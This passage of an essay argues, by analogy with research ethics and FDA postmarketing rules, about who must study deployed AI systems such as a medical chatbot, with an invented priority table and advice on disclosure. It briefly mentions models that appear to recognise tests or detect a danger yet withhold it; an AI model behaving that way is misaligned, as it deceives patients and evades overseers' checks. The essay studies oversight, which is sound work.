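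This reasoning doesn't apply to most outside interpretability researchers, because they have no relationship with the people affected. The fainting patient told these researchers nothing, gave them no permission and doesn't know they exist. Richardson thinks a neurologist who notices signs of disease in a stranger at a bus stop may have no duty to speak, but would have one if she noticed the same signs while examining a research participant. An outside AI researcher has even less connection to the patient than the neurologist has to the stranger, because the researcher has never seen the patient.

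The chatbot's developer is more like the lawyer in his office, since it invites people to describe their symptoms. Outsiders can also acquire some responsibility if they use patients' data. In *Secondary researchers' duties to return incidental findings and individual research results*, Richardson and Cho (2012) discuss scientists who study stored blood samples and never meet the donors. The donors gave the first team permission to share the samples, and anyone who later relies on that permission takes on some responsibility too. These scientists can meet that responsibility without contacting donors themselves.

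The same reasoning would apply if a hospital, with its patients' permission, gave a university team coded conversations. If the team read about a patient with dangerous symptoms who had stayed at home, it should alert the hospital, which could identify the patient. *Taking it to the bank*, another paper on stored samples, raises a concern about how strong such obligations are. A researcher who only downloads a model's weights has no permission from any patient, and so has no obligation of this kind.

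Richardson holds that even researchers with participants don't have to look for findings beyond what their study needs. Looking further would intrude more on participants' privacy, and the duty of care exists partly to make up for that intrusion. Testing a chatbot on invented conversations avoids this privacy problem, but removing an objection to looking doesn't create a duty to look.

### Whether geneticists must look for other diseases

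When geneticists sequence a volunteer's genome to study kidney disease, the same data may reveal a high risk of cancer. Gliwa and Berkman (2013), in *Do Researchers Have an Obligation to Actively Look for Genetic Incidental Findings?*, ask whether the geneticists must look for such risks. They assume that researchers must disclose important findings they come across by chance, and that volunteers have agreed to hear them. Researchers then have a duty to look only if looking would benefit volunteers greatly, volunteers can't get the information elsewhere, and the burden on researchers is reasonable.

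Gliwa and Berkman concluded that genomics researchers had no duty to look for incidental findings in 2013, but that one might arise. Pär Segerdahl summarises their reasons in the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *An obligation to look for incidental findings in genomics research?* Few people could get their genomes sequenced outside research, but the benefit of looking was still low and the burden high. Better technology could create the duty, which would disappear once ordinary clinics offered the same tests.

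A duty to study chatbots could also begin and end as circumstances change. It would grow as interpretability tools became more reliable and took fewer resources to use, and end once developers inspected their own products thoroughly. Outsiders would have no duty to study most closed products now, because the burden is too great and the benefit uncertain. They could already have a duty to study an open-weight model that hospitals use, if a simple probe might answer a question that tests have left open.

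Gliwa and Berkman also argue that researchers can't escape a duty to look just by telling participants they don't intend to. By the same reasoning, a developer can't escape its duty by adding "this is not medical advice" to every answer.

Segerdahl objects that many geneticists don't relate to participants as doctors do to patients, since they may not be doctors and may use samples that others collected years ago. In a comment on Segerdahl's post, Joanna Forsberg asks why researchers should search for things that clinics deliberately don't test for unless there is a medical reason. Unnecessary searches can do harm by raising false alarms. For example, an interpretability team that mistook a harmless feature for deception might persuade a hospital to drop a useful chatbot.

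Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, start from a duty everyone has to help others, even without a special relationship to them. It applies when the expected benefit is large relative to the burden and the burden is bearable. In one of their examples, you see someone drowning and have a 50% chance of reaching them with a life preserver. In another, you hear a shout that is equally likely to come from a drowning person or a prankster, and you can find out by walking to a nearby bridge. They argue that if you must throw the life preserver in the first case, you must go and look in the second.

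Koplin and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.7% of people carry a dangerous variant in one of 56 well-studied genes. If checking for these variants were as easy as pressing a button, researchers should do it. Because checking still takes a lot of work, Koplin and colleagues concede that researchers may not have this duty yet.

This is the medical argument that applies best to outside AI researchers, but they know much less than geneticists do. Geneticists have a list of variants to check, a rough idea of how common they are, and often a treatment to recommend. Interpretability researchers have no comparable list of dangerous features. They can't say whether the chance of a serious hidden fault in a given chatbot is 1.7% or 30%, and the developer may ignore whatever they find.

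### Studies that a regulator can order

Drug companies have a much more exact duty, because the FDA can order studies of approved drugs. It has had this power since March 2008, according to its *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. Under its draft guide for companies, *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), the agency can order a study to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of one, or to look for an unexpected one when existing data suggest it may exist. Serious risks include death, a hospital stay and lasting incapacity. Evidence about chemically related drugs can help justify an order.

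The FDA can order a study only if reports of side effects and its own system for analysing health data would not be enough, and a clinical trial only if other kinds of study would not be enough. Some of the studies it can order concern mechanisms. For example, a company may have to test in the laboratory whether a certain protein transports its drug, because this could cause the drug to reach toxic levels.

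The company has to follow a timetable, usually with dates for the final plan, the end of the study and the final report. If it misses a deadline without good cause, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, and more if the violation continues. The company may also lose the right to ship the drug between states.

Many postmarketing studies still take years. The FDA ordered 316 in fiscal year 2018. Its fiscal 2024 report listed 112 of these as complete and 75 as delayed, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. A developer may replace a chatbot's model several times in six years, so AI studies would need much shorter timetables.

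The FDA's power depends on companies wanting to keep selling their drugs. Nobody has similar power over a doctoral student who studies toy networks and sells nothing. The FDA's rules are therefore a good template for developers' duties, and they are stricter than the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. A duty for outside researchers can use the FDA's triggers and its order of methods, but not its enforcement.

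### Setting the terms

A suitable trigger for the duty would be high-stakes use together with a sign of serious risk that tests of the model's answers can't resolve. High-stakes use alone is too broad, because it would require studies of thousands of products that nobody has reason to suspect. Signs of serious risk might include a fault that returns after further training, a model that seems to recognise tests, or a known fault in another product built on the same model. This trigger would miss faults that give no outward sign, such as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, so developers should also inspect a product before anyone removes a human check on it.

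The date when a check on an AI system will be removed is also a natural deadline for studying it. In Utah, for example, a study of the prescribing software would be most useful before doctors stop approving every renewal. If no such change is planned, researchers could aim to finish well before the developer retires the model. Outside researchers who depend on others for access can't guarantee a date, but they can publish partial findings while people still use the product.

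Researchers understand enough when their answer to the question that prompted the study lets someone decide what to do. In the fainting case, a study might have to establish whether the chatbot detects the danger but withholds it, or fails to detect it, but not how the chatbot writes poetry. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that an explanation can be correct and still be too coarse to help anyone.

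Good research can fail to find a fault, so the duty can't require finding one, but a poor attempt shouldn't fulfill it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. Researchers should at least test an explanation by intervening on the model, and publish the result even if they find nothing. Orgad and colleagues sensibly suggest that any proposed repair should work better than written instructions or further training, keep working when conditions vary, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

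Developers owe all of this for their own products. Responsibility is harder to divide among other parties, and Richardson admits that it is also hard to divide in medicine, where sponsors, governments and hospitals all take part in research. A hospital and a developer could settle some of this in advance by stating in their contract who will investigate a serious fault and how soon. Outside researchers have no such contract, so their share of the responsibility depends on how demanding the duty is.

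### Three versions for outside researchers

The least demanding form of the duty would require authors to state whether the model they studied is in use and, if they know, where. For example, they might write that a company uses this version of the model to summarise hospital records, and that they know of no other high-stakes use. Authors who studied a toy network would write that nobody uses it.

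Almost anyone could accept this duty, including Bau, who defends curiosity, and people who think that only companies have a duty to study their products. It requires nobody to change what they study, and it would begin to provide the missing evidence on how often researchers study systems in use. Authors often can't find out which products run on a model, so they would need the option to answer "unknown". Their statements could also be empty. The NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to discuss their work's broader impact in 2020, then replaced this with a checklist a year later. But it is harder to be vague about a model's name and version than about its effect on society. Because this is only a duty of candour, it would help the fainting patient only if it led someone to study the chatbot.

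A more demanding version would have the field, or its funders, reserve a share of effort for systems in high-stakes use. A foundation might set aside 10% of its interpretability grants. Koplin and colleagues defend a similar duty, which falls mainly on institutions because they set the rules that researchers follow. In Koplin and colleagues' view, an institution can bear a burden that doesn't seriously jeopardise its main purpose. They also cite Singer's later suggestion that financially comfortable people give roughly 5% of their income to charity. A fixed share stops a general duty from taking over someone's life, but no argument shows that the right share for interpretability is 10% rather than 5% or 20%.

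Gao and Bau could accept this version if the rest of the money stayed available for other work. Google DeepMind's team could welcome the studies as practice for future systems. Biderman and colleagues might agree if the money also paid for studying how deployed models developed their faults during training. Even those who assign the duty to companies could accept it if developers paid into a fund they didn't control.

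The main difficulty is that nobody speaks for the field, so nobody is clearly to blame if it does too little. Funders can at least decide to reserve a share of their money for studying systems already in use. Public funders have the strongest reason to do so, because the people these systems affect help pay for the research.

The strictest version would require each researcher to prioritize studying systems in high-stakes use. Someone who held the strong form of Singer's principle could accept this if they also believed that such studies would prevent more harm than anything else interpretability researchers could do. That second belief is hard to defend while simpler methods often work better. If everyone followed the rule, few people would develop new tools, and studies of deployed systems would eventually suffer too. However, in-house researchers whose job is to make one medical chatbot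 safe do have to put that chatbot first.

A reserved share is the most defensible of these options for outside researchers. Journals and conferences could also ask for a statement of use, since it takes so little effort.

### Choosing which system to study

A funder with a reserved share still has to choose among systems. Dent argues that the number of people affected and the severity of the harm can justify the cost of extra scrutiny. Even a model that is wrong only 1% of the time can harm thousands of people if enough people depend on it. But a large possible harm is a poor reason to study a system if the study has no chance of preventing it. A simple formula takes both points into account:

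priority = (people affected × chance of an undetected failure × severity × chance that the study finds it × chance that someone acts) ÷ cost.

"People affected" means the number of people the failure, if it exists, would harm while the product remains in use. "Undetected" means ordinary tests have missed the failure and nobody else is likely to find it in time. The chance that the study finds the failure is conditional on the failure existing, and the chance that someone acts is conditional on the study finding it.

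The three systems below and all the numbers are invented. The systems are a medical chatbot that may wrongly reassure patients, hiring software that may unfairly reject applicants, and a hospital model that may delay intensive care. Severity is the average harm to each person affected, with an unfair rejection counted as 1.

| Invented system | People affected | Chance of undetected failure | Severity | Chance study finds it | Chance someone acts | Cost (thousands of dollars) | Priority |
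|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot | 2,000 | 30% | 20 | 20% | 50% | 100 | 12 |
| Hiring software | 20,000 | 40% | 1 | 50% | 10% | 50 | 8 |
| Intensive-care model | 100 | 20% | 50 | 40% | 90% | 60 | 6 |

For the chatbot, the calculation is 2,000 × 0.3 × 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 12, so the funder would study it first. Suppose the chatbot's developer has ignored the last few reports from outsiders, and the funder lowers the chance that someone acts from 50% to 20%. The chatbot's priority falls to 4.8, which moves it from first place to last. Before paying for the study, the funder could try to get the developer to agree to act on the results.

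A moral judgement can change the order just as easily. The table treats 20 unfair rejections as equal to one patient wrongly staying at home. Someone who weighted an unfair rejection twice as heavily as the table does would give the hiring software a priority of 16 and study it first. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it shows the funder that the choice of which system to study first depends on it.

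Small differences in priority mean little. If each of the six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. At worst, with every error in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 64. A funder should therefore take a hundredfold difference seriously but treat priorities of 12, 8 and 6 as roughly equal. It could choose between systems with similar priorities on other grounds, such as which system's users have the fewest alternatives.

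The formula also omits some things that matter, including a rejected applicant's claim to an explanation (it counts only the harm of the rejection) and what a study might teach researchers about other models. If several products use the same open-weight model, the funder can at least add up the people affected by all of them, although a fault in the model may not appear in every product.

### Stating what an analysis covered

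A hospital that reads "we found no evidence of deception" needs to know how likely the researchers were to find deception if there was any. Besides the details Barez and colleagues ask for, a useful coverage statement would include the model version, the layers and kinds of conversation the researchers examined, how much their tools failed to capture, and what they left out.

An invented example might read: "We examined 4 of the model's 48 layers in 3,000 English conversations about fainting and chest pain. Our autoencoder captured 85% of the variation in activations at those layers. We did not examine conversations longer than ten messages or the company's own changes to the model." A hospital whose patients often write in Spanish would know from this that the study might not apply to them.

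The most important number is the detection rate, or how often the method finds a fault that is really there. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults in copies of the model and asking colleagues who don't know which copies have them to search. Let *p* be the chance of a fault before the study, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms. If the study finds nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is

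*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The invented chatbot has a 30% chance of a fault, and the study has a 20% chance of finding a fault if there is one. If false alarms occur 10% of the time, a study that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault only from 30% to about 28%. With a detection rate of 90%, the same result would lower it to less than 5%. Researchers could truthfully report finding no fault in either case, but only the second study would give the hospital much reassurance.

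Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true detection rate could be lower than the estimate. Researchers who can't estimate the detection rate should say so, and shouldn't present a failure to find faults as evidence that the product is safe.

### Telling the developer before publishing

Computer security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the company responsible and publish it later. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles such reports, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw within that time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.

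Interpretability researchers could follow the same steps. They would send the developer the model version, the conversations that reveal the fault, the evidence from inside the model, and a planned publication date. The developer could correct mistakes and ask for more time, but could not veto publication. Researchers should also test whether the fault affects the chatbot's answers, because a worrying pattern in the activations may have no effect on patients.

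Most security flaws do harm only when an attacker exploits them, so keeping them secret protects users for a while. A chatbot that gives in to worried patients harms them without any attacker, and each week of secrecy puts more people at risk. Researchers can often warn people about a problem without revealing techniques that could be misused. For example, they could quickly tell hospitals and regulators that the chatbot gives unsafe advice about fainting, but withhold anything that would help someone disable its safeguards. If patients are in immediate danger, researchers shouldn't wait for the developer's reply before giving the warning.

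A fault in a shared model can affect many companies at once. Researchers who discovered the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors told chip makers in mid-2017. The public learned of the flaws in January 2018, after the industry had spent months on repairs. With an open-weight model, some users may never install a repaired version. Publishing a way to remove such a model's safeguards is therefore harder to justify than publishing a warning about its medical advice.

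Reporting can also be risky for researchers, since probing a commercial chatbot may break its terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and better ways to share a report with every company whose systems may have the same flaw.

A duty to disclose flaws gives developers a reason not to look inside their models, because a developer that never looks has nothing to disclose. Richardson discusses a similar temptation in medicine. Researchers who scan people's colons could change their software so that it no longer shows the rest of the abdomen, where they might notice a tumour. Richardson doesn't object if this makes the scans easier to read. But doing it only to avoid responsibility would be like getting drunk at the beach to avoid having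 to rescue anyone.

American drug law limits this kind of evasion. Companies must report on safety studies they start voluntarily, and the FDA can order studies they would rather not do. Without a similar power over AI developers, a rule requiring them only to disclose their findings would reward the developers that study their systems least.
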